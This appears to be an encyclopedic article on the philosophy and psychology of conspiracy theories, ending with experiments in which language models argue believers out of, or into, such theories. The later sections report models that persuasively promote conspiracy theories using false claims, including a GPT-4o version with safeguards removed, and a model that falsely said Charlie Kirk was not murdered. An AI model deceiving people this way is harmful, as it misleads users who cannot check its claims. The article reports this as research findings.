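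In *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, Pigden (1995) replies that Popper refuted a theory nobody holds. Even the most suspicious politicians try to foil their enemies' plots, so they must think plots can fail. Conspiracies may still explain a good deal even if they don't explain everything.

Pigden also rejects the premise that conspiracies rarely succeed. Every coup requires a conspiracy, and some coups work. In 1688, a group of English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to invade. William raised an army without revealing its purpose, and leading officers of King James II arranged in advance to desert. William took the throne. Failed plots can matter as much as successful ones. Pigden points out that the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 led to the collapse of the Soviet Union.

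Popper may have had a different target. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was criticising a way of doing social science, and he thought social science should explain the consequences that nobody intended. That is sensible advice, but it has little bearing on whether a particular plot took place. The Watergate conspirators did conspire, even though they failed.

### Theories that need more and more liars

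In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) looked for features that separate unwarranted conspiracy theories from the rest. His candidates were that unwarranted theories contradict an official account, allege bad intentions, link seemingly unrelated events and rely on details the official account leaves unexplained. But the theories about Watergate and Iran–Contra had all these features too, so Keeley concluded that no such list can identify unwarranted theories in advance.

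Keeley's main example is the Oklahoma City bombing, for which courts convicted Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols. One theory says that a federal agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, knew about the bombing beforehand, bungled an attempt to stop it and then hid its failure. Doubters of the official account find it odd that McVeigh drove away in a car without number plates. He answers that even the best theory won't fit all the data, because some of the data will be wrong.

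Keeley objects to the growing distrust that a conspiracy theory requires when no good evidence for it appears. The FBI investigated the bombing and reported no cover-up, so a believer has to conclude that the FBI is in on it. Reporters found nothing either, so the believer has to distrust them too. Keeley doesn't object that such theories are unfalsifiable. Physicists can assume that neutrinos aren't trying to avoid detection, but anyone investigating President Nixon had to expect false leads.

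Suppose the theory starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If it were true, the FBI would keep quiet one time in five and the press one time in ten. If it were false, neither would have anything to report. Silence from both divides the odds by 50, which lowers them to 1 to 200, a probability of about 0.5%.

A believer can deny that these checks were independent, as when one group controls a series of inquiries. If the FBI relied on the agency's own records, and reporters relied on the FBI, their silence adds little evidence against the theory. Keeley's argument is therefore stronger against some theories than others. It is very strong against Holocaust denial, another of his examples, because anyone who could fake the deaths of six million people could fake almost any other event in history, but it is weak against theories about a scandal that few outsiders have investigated.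 Because some theories require more distrust than others, Keeley's argument is compatible with particularism, and other philosophers count him as a particularist.

### Is the fault in the believer?

In *Vice Epistemology*, Cassam (2016) looks for the fault in the believer's character. His invented example, Oliver, thinks that government agents used explosives to bring down the World Trade Center. Oliver's reason is that he read on a website that aircraft couldn't have done it. Cassam thinks this doesn't explain why Oliver trusts the website and dismisses the engineers who have refuted it. Cassam attributes this to Oliver being gullible, prejudiced and cynical about legitimate sources. Cassam calls these traits intellectual vices because they get in the way of effective and responsible inquiry. Oliver may be unable to help having them, and he may be sensible in other matters, such as choosing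 a mortgage.

Particularists can refuse to generalize from Oliver to all conspiracy theorists. Cassam stipulates that Oliver's theory is demonstrably false and his sources are bad, so we know Oliver is wrong before we consider his character. A reporter with the same distrust of official denials would have done well covering Watergate in 1972. Whether a readiness to suspect plots impedes inquiry depends on how many plots there are, so it might be a vice where officials are honest and useful where they are corrupt. Someone with a crippled epistemology might also reach Oliver's conclusion without any of his vices.

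Cassam cites research on conspiracy mentality as evidence that people have traits of this kind. But he concedes that this research doesn't test his further hypothesis that conspiracist thinking comes from deeper vices such as gullibility. Meyer (2019) tested it more directly in *Fake News, Conspiracy, and Intellectual Vice*, using a questionnaire to measure the intellectual virtues of 975 Americans. People with more vices were more likely to endorse conspiracy theories, as Cassam would expect. They were also more likely to endorse fake news, so the vices may lead people to accept many kinds of false claims, whether or not those claims involve a conspiracy.

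### Beliefs that no evidence can touch

*Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* (Napolitano, 2021) defines a conspiracy theory as a way of holding a belief. The believer takes the conspiracy itself as a reason to dismiss any contrary evidence they might meet in normal life. Two people can therefore believe the same story when only one of them has a conspiracy theory. In one of Napolitano's examples, a person thinks that drug companies are hiding acupuncture's power to cure most common diseases. If this person would reconsider when acupuncture failed to cure a case of flu, the belief isn't a conspiracy theory.

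In symbols, with C for the conspiracy and E for any such contrary evidence, a self-insulated believer has

P(C|E) = P(C)

Napolitano argues that, under Bayes' rule, belief in a conspiracy can rationally withstand all possible evidence in only two cases. In one, the believer is already certain, but nobody can rationally be certain of a secret plot. In the other, all possible evidence is equally likely whether or not there was a plot. This requires a theory too vague to predict anything, such as the claim that somebody planned the September 11 attacks and is hiding the truth. If a theory instead claims that a specific explosive brought down the towers, finding too little residue would count against it.

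Believers can respond to such a failure by retreating to a vaguer version of the theory. This may be legitimate, but it should lower their confidence. Suppose a man gives a 30% chance to official involvement in the attacks, made up of 10% for a plot with explosives and 20% for a plot without them. He then learns that there were no explosives. If he drops the explosives from his theory but stays at 30%, he ignores the evidence. Official involvement now accounts for 20 of the remaining 90 percentage points, so his confidence in it should fall to about 22%.

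Particularists can accept most of this reasoning but reject the definition. If a conspiracy theory is by definition a belief that no evidence could change, then holding one is, unsurprisingly, irrational. But the definition gives people no reason to doubt an allegation they have just heard. Napolitano accepts that it is the believers who are irrational, not the theories themselves.

Many particularists also worry that a negative label helps powerful people escape scrutiny. Pigden describes an Australian court case over the spy memoir *Spycatcher*. A lawyer suggested to Sir Robert Armstrong, the British Cabinet Secretary, that the government had let a friendly author publish an earlier book on the same affair. Armstrong called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and denied it. Pigden thinks the allegation was probably true. Napolitano replies that a narrow definition of "conspiracy theory"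 excludes most allegations of conspiracy, and cites research by Michael Wood suggesting that calling a claim a conspiracy theory doesn't make people believe it less.

### Should people defer to experts?

Conspiracy theories typically contradict the people and institutions best placed to know. Levy (2007), in *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories*, argues that it is almost never rational to accept such a theory. He thinks that many kinds of knowledge are available only to members of a community of inquirers. Someone who rejects the community's account therefore risks losing the means to check her own theory. An amateur who decides that every epidemiologist is lying, for example, can no longer use their data.

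In *Expertise and conspiracy theories*, Dentith (2018) rejects the premise that official accounts generally come from experts. An institution can endorse an account for political reasons, and experts can be insincere or part of the plot. In the Moscow Trials of the 1930s, Stalin's government convicted former Bolshevik leaders of conspiring against it. The Dewey Commission, an independent inquiry, correctly concluded that these were show trials, but the Soviet government dismissed that finding as a conspiracy theory.

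Levy could answer that Stalin's government was never a proper authority on the fairness of its own trials. That is a good answer, but it means people must work out which authorities deserve their trust before deferring to any, and which ones do often depends on the facts of the case.

Dentith adds that there are no accredited experts in conspiracy theories, as there are in physics. Judging whether the government destroyed the World Trade Center takes some knowledge of both engineering and politics, so people have to combine expertise from both fields. But evidence from one field can be enough to refute the theory. If it requires explosives and engineers can show that there were none, it fails regardless of what political scientists think.

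Other philosophers have tried to connect the class more closely to expertise. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) offers a new definition of conspiracy theories, tied to epistemic authority, that implies generalism, but a particularist will reject the definition.

### Dentith's case, and what a prior can do

Dentith's case for particularism starts from real conspiracies, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and the Allies' huge deception campaign around the D-Day landings. Since people do conspire, the fact that a theory alleges a conspiracy doesn't show that it is false. Dentith allows that a theory's resemblance to earlier ones can help to set its prior probability. But the evidence for a theory may be stronger or weaker than the evidence for those it resembles, so people still have to examine it.

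A moderate generalist can agree with nearly all of this. Generalists need only think that belonging to the class is a reason for doubt, which good evidence can outweigh. The two sides then disagree mainly about how low the prior probability should be and which class of theories should set it.

The choice of class can matter a great deal. Suppose that 5% of the plots alleged on an anonymous forum are real, compared with 40% of those alleged by experienced investigative reporters. A new allegation comes with evidence that is 20 times as likely if the plot is real as if it is not. That evidence raises the probability of a real plot from 5% to 51% if the allegation comes from the forum, and from 40% to 93% if it comes from the reporters. A single prior for all conspiracy theories would ignore this difference between sources, so particularists have the stronger argument here. But someone who knows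 nothing about the source and has no time to investigate can do little better than rely on the record of similar stories.

Boudry's reason for suspicion is that people can invent a conspiracy theory about any event, whatever the evidence, and he gives a recipe for doing so. This reason doesn't depend on how many theories have been true. If people produce a murder theory after every celebrity's death, the appearance of one after a particular death should neither raise nor lower the probability of murder.

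In an essay for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Boudry and Napolitano urged philosophers to stop talking about generalism and particularism. In a 2024 reply, Dentith and Tsapos defended keeping the distinction.

### Do large plots leak?

Keeley makes another argument against big conspiracies, which is that government agencies can't keep secrets. Someone will feel guilty or see an advantage in talking, and will tell a reporter, a lover or a relative. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this idea into a model:

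φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Here p is the chance that any one conspirator exposes the plot in a given year, and N is the number of conspirators. The chance that at least one of them exposes it in a year is φ, and L is the chance that the plot has come out after t years.

Grimes estimated the leak rate, p, from three real cases: the mass surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, the Tuskegee syphilis study and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. The surveillance programme gave the lowest rate, about 4 leaks per million conspirators per year, and the FBI case gave a rate about 60 times as high. Grimes deliberately chose figures that favour conspirators. For the surveillance programme, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as being in on the secret, which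 lowers the estimated rate per person.

He then applied the lowest rate to the theory that NASA faked the moon landings. NASA employed 411,000 people at its peak in 1965. If all of them had known about a hoax, the chance of exposure would have been 81% in any one year and would have passed 95% after 3.68 years.

The formula underestimates how quickly very large plots would be exposed, because it treats φ, a yearly probability, as a rate. Since φ can't exceed 1, even a plot with a billion members would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. If each of the 411,000 conspirators in the moon hoax had an independent chance p of talking each year, the hoax would reach 95% in less than two years. Grimes (2016) fixed a different mistake in *Correction*, five weeks after the original paper. In the first version, the probability that a plot had already been exposed could fall as conspirators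 died, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. The correction did not change the moon hoax figure for a constant number of conspirators.

A more serious objection is that Grimes estimates the leak rate only from exposed plots, since nobody can count the ones that remain secret. He acknowledges that this could make his rate too high, though he thinks his other assumptions more than compensate. Suppose that for every secret programme that comes out within six years, nine others of the same size don't. The true rate would then be about a seventh of his estimate, and the moon hoax would have a 95% chance of exposure within about 14 years. The objection makes the exact figures unreliable, but it doesn't make it plausible that hundreds of thousands of people could keep such a secret.

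A believer's better reply is that only a few people knew. Grimes answers that scientists who weren't involved would notice false data. That is persuasive for climate research, where many independent groups can check one another, but many of NASA's 411,000 workers would have had no such data to check. By his own figures, a plot with 250 members has only a 5% chance of being exposed within 50 years. The leak argument therefore counts against theories that need a great many informed participants, not against conspiracy theories in general, and we have to examine each theory to see whether it needs that many.

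People can also speak up without exposing anything. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI about its forensic tests, and they ignored him for years. Others questioned the ethics of the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until 1972.

### Deciding without knowing the odds

Tsapos looks for a position between the two camps. Particularists admit that some belief in conspiracy theories is irrational, so they need to say what separates it from rational belief. The usual answers require a probability, either an objective one or the believer's own estimate. Tsapos argues that this requirement limits their use, and instead treats belief as a choice that people make without knowing the probabilities. The choice can serve aims besides having true beliefs.

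The payoffs from the example of the amateur detectives investigating Olof Palme's murder show how such a choice could go.

| | Theory is true | Theory is false |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | 50 | −10 |
| Don't believe | −2 | 10 |

Under a cautious rule called "maximin", the detective chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He therefore does not believe the theory, since −2 is better than −10. Under another standard rule, "minimax regret", he chooses the option that minimises the most he could lose by choosing wrongly. Failing to believe a true theory would leave him 52 points worse off than believing it, while believing a false one would leave him 20 points worse off than not believing it, so he believes. Two detectives with the same information and payoffs could therefore disagree because they follow different recognised rules.

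A generalist can reject the premise that the probabilities are unknown. We have overwhelming evidence that the Earth is not flat, so we don't need a rule for total uncertainty to decide whether it is. Tsapos's approach is more useful early in an investigation, when a person has little idea of the probabilities.

### May a study treat belief as an error?

Psychologists have often studied conspiracy beliefs as a problem to solve, and Napolitano notes that some philosophers have accused them of "pathologizing" believers. Tsapos argues in *What Is Interesting about Conspiracy Theories?* that the dispute over definitions arises because researchers have two motives. Those who want to know why people cling to absurd stories have good reason to choose absurd theories, while those who want to know how people decide whether to suspect a plot need to include true, false and unresolved ones.

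Even if generalism is right, a psychologist isn't justified in scoring belief as an error before examining the theory. A theory with a low prior can still be true, and a participant may have evidence that outweighs the prior. To call a belief false or irrational, researchers need evidence about that particular theory, and usually about what the believer had heard. Researchers who lack this evidence also invite the objection that their findings are circular.

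In many studies, researchers don't need to judge whether anyone is mistaken. For example, they can test whether feeling threatened makes people more suspicious without deciding if the suspicion is justified. Avoiding that judgment is safer with general questionnaires, since nobody could show that it is wrong to think politicians usually hide their real motives.

Napolitano wants a definition that psychologists can use, but they would have to change their methods to use this one. Agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire shows at most that a person believes in a plot, not that they would dismiss all evidence against it. To identify self-insulated beliefs, researchers would have to ask believers what would change their minds, show them evidence of that kind, and see whether it does.

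## Do believers change their minds when shown counterevidence?

Researchers have now shown counterevidence to thousands of believers and measured how much their beliefs changed. The main explanations of conspiracy belief predict different results. If people accept a theory because it comforts them, motivated reasoning should lead them to dismiss evidence against it. They should also dismiss it if they treat every rebuttal as part of the cover-up. But if they believe mainly because they lack good information, supplying it should change their minds.

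How much counterevidence should change believers' minds depends on how far they trust its source. Suppose Tom is 80% sure that NASA faked the moon landings, and someone shows him evidence that is ten times as likely if the landings were real. If he trusts the speaker completely, his confidence should fall to 29% under Bayes' rule. If he thinks there is an even chance that the speaker would say the same thing whatever the truth, it should fall only to 69%. A small change therefore doesn't prove that Tom wants to keep his belief, though it would be hard to explain a large change if he wanted to keep it at any cost.

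### Earlier corrections

Most early attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs achieved little. O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants. Factual counterarguments lowered belief by only about 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations. The effects were much larger, around one standard deviation, when people saw the counterarguments before the theory, but those results can't show whether believers change their minds. A three-month university course on telling science from pseudoscience also had a large effect. They counted Swami and colleagues' experiments with word puzzles and difficult fonts as successes, but later attempts to replicate those experiments failed.

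A later meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, combined 273 results from 27,996 people. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, arguments about a theory's specific dates and numbers worked better than general encouragement to be sceptical. Interventions also worked better when they addressed the same beliefs the questionnaire measured.

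### Arguing with a language model

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) put the average effect in those 273 results at only 0.16 standard deviations. They suspected that most corrections were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people who believe the same theory may rely on different evidence. A language model, a program that writes replies to what a person types, can respond to each person's own reasons.

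Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept those who answered 50 or more. They gave the model these participants' reasons and told it to talk a randomly chosen group out of the theory over three rounds of messages. The control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

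Belief fell more in the group that discussed their theory than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. Those who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial confidence. In the first experiment, 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and two months, and found no sign that belief had recovered.

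Those figures come from the original paper, whose published data contained errors. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently, and faulty code added stray rows to the dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

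The lasting change is hard for the needs account to explain. The model mostly offered other explanations of the evidence, not comfort or company, so any need the theory had been meeting was presumably still there two months later and should have drawn people back. But the effect was only 5.8 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. Motives might explain this small effect, but these people may also have had more evidence for the model to answer.

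Motives should be strongest when a theory involves prejudice or party loyalty. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, suggests that prejudice may drive belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. Arguing with a language model substantially reduced their belief, and those who had disliked Jews became more favourable towards them. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports similar success with a large volume of balanced facts, where earlier fact-based attempts had failed. People can evidently be persuaded despite prejudice or partisanship, though neither result shows that these have no effect.

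### Does the messenger matter?

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether people were deferring to a machine that seemed clever and impartial. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though all were talking to the same language model. The label made no significant difference in how much their beliefs changed. Only 45% of the "expert" group clearly took their partner for a human, and 21% suspected an AI, but the result was the same when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI.

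About half the participants had no conspiracy theory to report and discussed another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Their confidence fell by 5 points, while confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10. If conspiracy theories were unusually resistant to evidence, confidence in them should have fallen less. But participants weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

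Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite people seeing them as AI, not because of it.

Trust in the source still has some influence, as Tom's case would suggest. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were less persuaded by a model they thought was politically biased. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand pooled three of their experiments, the effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a 7-point scale, but it was still nearly 11 points among people with low trust.

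### Which part of the conversation changes minds?

In two experiments with 2,193 American believers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied one feature of the conversation at a time (*Just the Facts*, 2026).

| Version of the conversation | People | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Standard | 333 | 10.9 |
| Model informs and doesn't try to persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
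| Model keeps its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Researchers reveal that the model will try to persuade | 132 | 9.1 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the person's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| People rate their belief before giving their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| Model may not use facts or reasoned argument | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
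| Standard | 336 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 364 | 11.8 |
| Unrelated topic | 203 | 1.4 |

Only the ban on facts clearly weakened the effect, reducing the fall in belief to about a third of that in the standard conversation. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic in the second experiment.

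However, the ban changed the model's style of persuasion as well as its use of facts. Its messages still described the theory as false, but they were full of analogies and appeals to feeling. Ninety-one percent of its opening messages contained both an acknowledgement of the emotions behind the belief and an appeal to think about those affected by the event, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Some believers may have found this irritating. In one of the researchers' analyses, heavier use of such appeals was associated with slightly smaller changes in belief. The gap between 10.9 and 3.8 could therefore be partly due to poor tactics.

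The similar results for the other versions are less conclusive than they look, because each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half the standard effect. If revealing the model's purpose reduced its influence by a quarter, the experiment would probably miss it.

Believers don't seem to need a large volume of argument to change their minds. Replies with half as many words and a third fewer factual claims showed no sign of a weaker effect. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation (margin of error 58% to 101%). This makes it unlikely that believers changed their minds mainly because the conversation wore them down or built rapport.

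The experiments fit less neatly with the idea that believers simply lack information. If that were the problem, people who had already heard many counterarguments should have changed their minds less, because they had less to learn. Costello and colleagues asked participants beforehand how many they had heard and found no such difference. They suggest that people need to hear the right counterevidence, which many may never have encountered. But participants who said the counterarguments they had heard were weak changed less than others, even though they should have had the most to gain from better ones. Perhaps some people find any argument against their theory weak. The researchers ran this analysis, along with several others, after seeing the data, so the result is only suggestive.

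Participants also reported whether their friends and family shared the belief. Those surrounded by fellow believers were not reliably harder to persuade, which seems to count against the view that groups sustain such beliefs. However, among the quarter of participants whose beliefs had the most support from people close to them, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group, compared with about 13 in the whole sample. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. Participants were also alone at a computer, without friends to answer the model's arguments.

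### Theories that are only days old

If arguments change believers' minds mainly through facts, they should be less effective when hardly any facts are known. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied two such cases. They questioned Americans within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first experiment included 472 participants who suspected a conspiracy, and the second included 1,042.

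Arguing with a language model lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with discussing something irrelevant. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of 15 checked facts about the event did, so the list itself lowered belief by only about a point. People apparently need facts or arguments that address their own reasons for suspicion, not just accurate facts about the event.

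The model had little evidence to offer in the Trump conversations. It more often urged caution while so little was known, and asked people what would support their suspicions, than it did when arguing about older theories. Both are reasonable responses to someone who is 70% sure of a plot a week after a shooting. The new theories may also have been easier to weaken because believers had little evidence for them.

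Questions alone may weaken some beliefs. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* tested a chatbot that asked people about their reasons and doubts but offered no facts. The participants were chosen because they believed a conspiracy theory without being certain of it, rating their belief from 6 to 9 out of 10. On average, belief fell after people talked to the chatbot, and it also fell when others wrote about their reasons or reservations. But a group chosen for its high first ratings will tend to give somewhat lower second ratings anyway. The people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere didn't change at all.

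It is unclear whether losing one conspiracy belief makes people less suspicious of the next event. Two months after the Trump experiment, a second gunman was found near Trump. People who had argued with the model had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about this gunman would stay hidden from most people. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable overall effect on theories about a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks later.

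A model instructed to argue against a plot will do so even if the plot is real. It can also get basic facts wrong. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, it generated the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered.

### Do people follow the truth or the argument?

When people lose belief in a false theory after hearing counterevidence, they may be recognising the truth or just following whoever gives them a detailed argument. To find out which, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against it. An automated check classed 91% of the theories as false.

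| Version of OpenAI's GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

When the model was allowed to make false claims, it promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. So the earlier experiments show that people respond to specific claims they mostly can't check, not that people can tell good evidence from bad.

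This response isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who hears a dozen apparent facts in favour of a plot, from a speaker with no obvious reason to lie, should become more confident in it. The fault lies in the information they were given. That fits the view that people can reach false beliefs by trusting the wrong sources. The same willingness to listen can lead people into a conspiracy theory or out of one.

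Truth did seem to have one advantage. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far. But participants started at about 55 on average, so a 40-point fall would take a typical person to 15, whereas a 40-point rise would take them to 95, close to the end of the scale. This lack of room may explain part of the difference.

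Telling the model to be accurate gave better evidence that truth has an advantage. It cut the model's success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds but hardly affected its success in debunking them, presumably because true facts offer little support for a false theory. Belief still rose by 4.6 points when the model promoted a theory under this instruction, since a speaker can mislead people by selecting which true facts to mention. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for the theories.

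The new beliefs were also easy to correct. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. However, a belief that is only a few minutes old is easy to change, and an admission of deception is unusually strong evidence against a source.

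In the 2024 experiments, about 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MKUltra. Arguing with the model did not reliably lower their belief, and the effect differed clearly from that on believers in other theories. One would hope for this result from a model whose claims were mostly true. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and found 127 true and one misleading. But 1% is only about 26 people, far too few to show that believers in true theories generally keep their beliefs when a persuasive opponent argues against them.

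### How many still believe?

Most believers still believed the conspiracy theory when the conversation ended. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, still above the midpoint of 50. Among people who began above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

People also differ widely in how much they change their minds. In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants why the model had or hadn't persuaded them. Excluding those who got the version without facts, 1,058 people answered, and 474 of them (45%) had not lowered their rating at all. The overall fall was 11 or 12 points, so the rest must have lowered theirs by about 20 points on average.

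The people whose beliefs didn't change may have wanted to keep their theory, or may have had a self-insulated belief of the kind Napolitano describes. They may also have distrusted the model or heard its best arguments before. Some complained that the model lacked evidence or was biased. A final average near 66 doesn't show which explanation is right, because Tom, with no motive to resist the evidence, would end at 69% after hearing strong evidence from a speaker he half trusted. Researchers could learn more by asking people beforehand how much they trust the model and what evidence would change their minds, then checking whether those who didn't change their minds had been given that evidence.

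The most committed believers may never have taken part. Participants were paid volunteers on online research platforms, and the researchers don't know whether the method would work on people who are active in conspiracy groups. However, the volunteers in *Just the Facts* signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left once they found out. In the second experiment, 5% of those in the standard conversation dropped out, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect remained large when the researchers assumed that the dropouts hadn't changed their minds.

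Believers are paid to listen to counterevidence in experiments, but not in ordinary life. Costello, Pennycook and Rand doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to argue with a chatbot. Good counterevidence can therefore persuade many of the people who hear it and still do little to reduce the number of believers.
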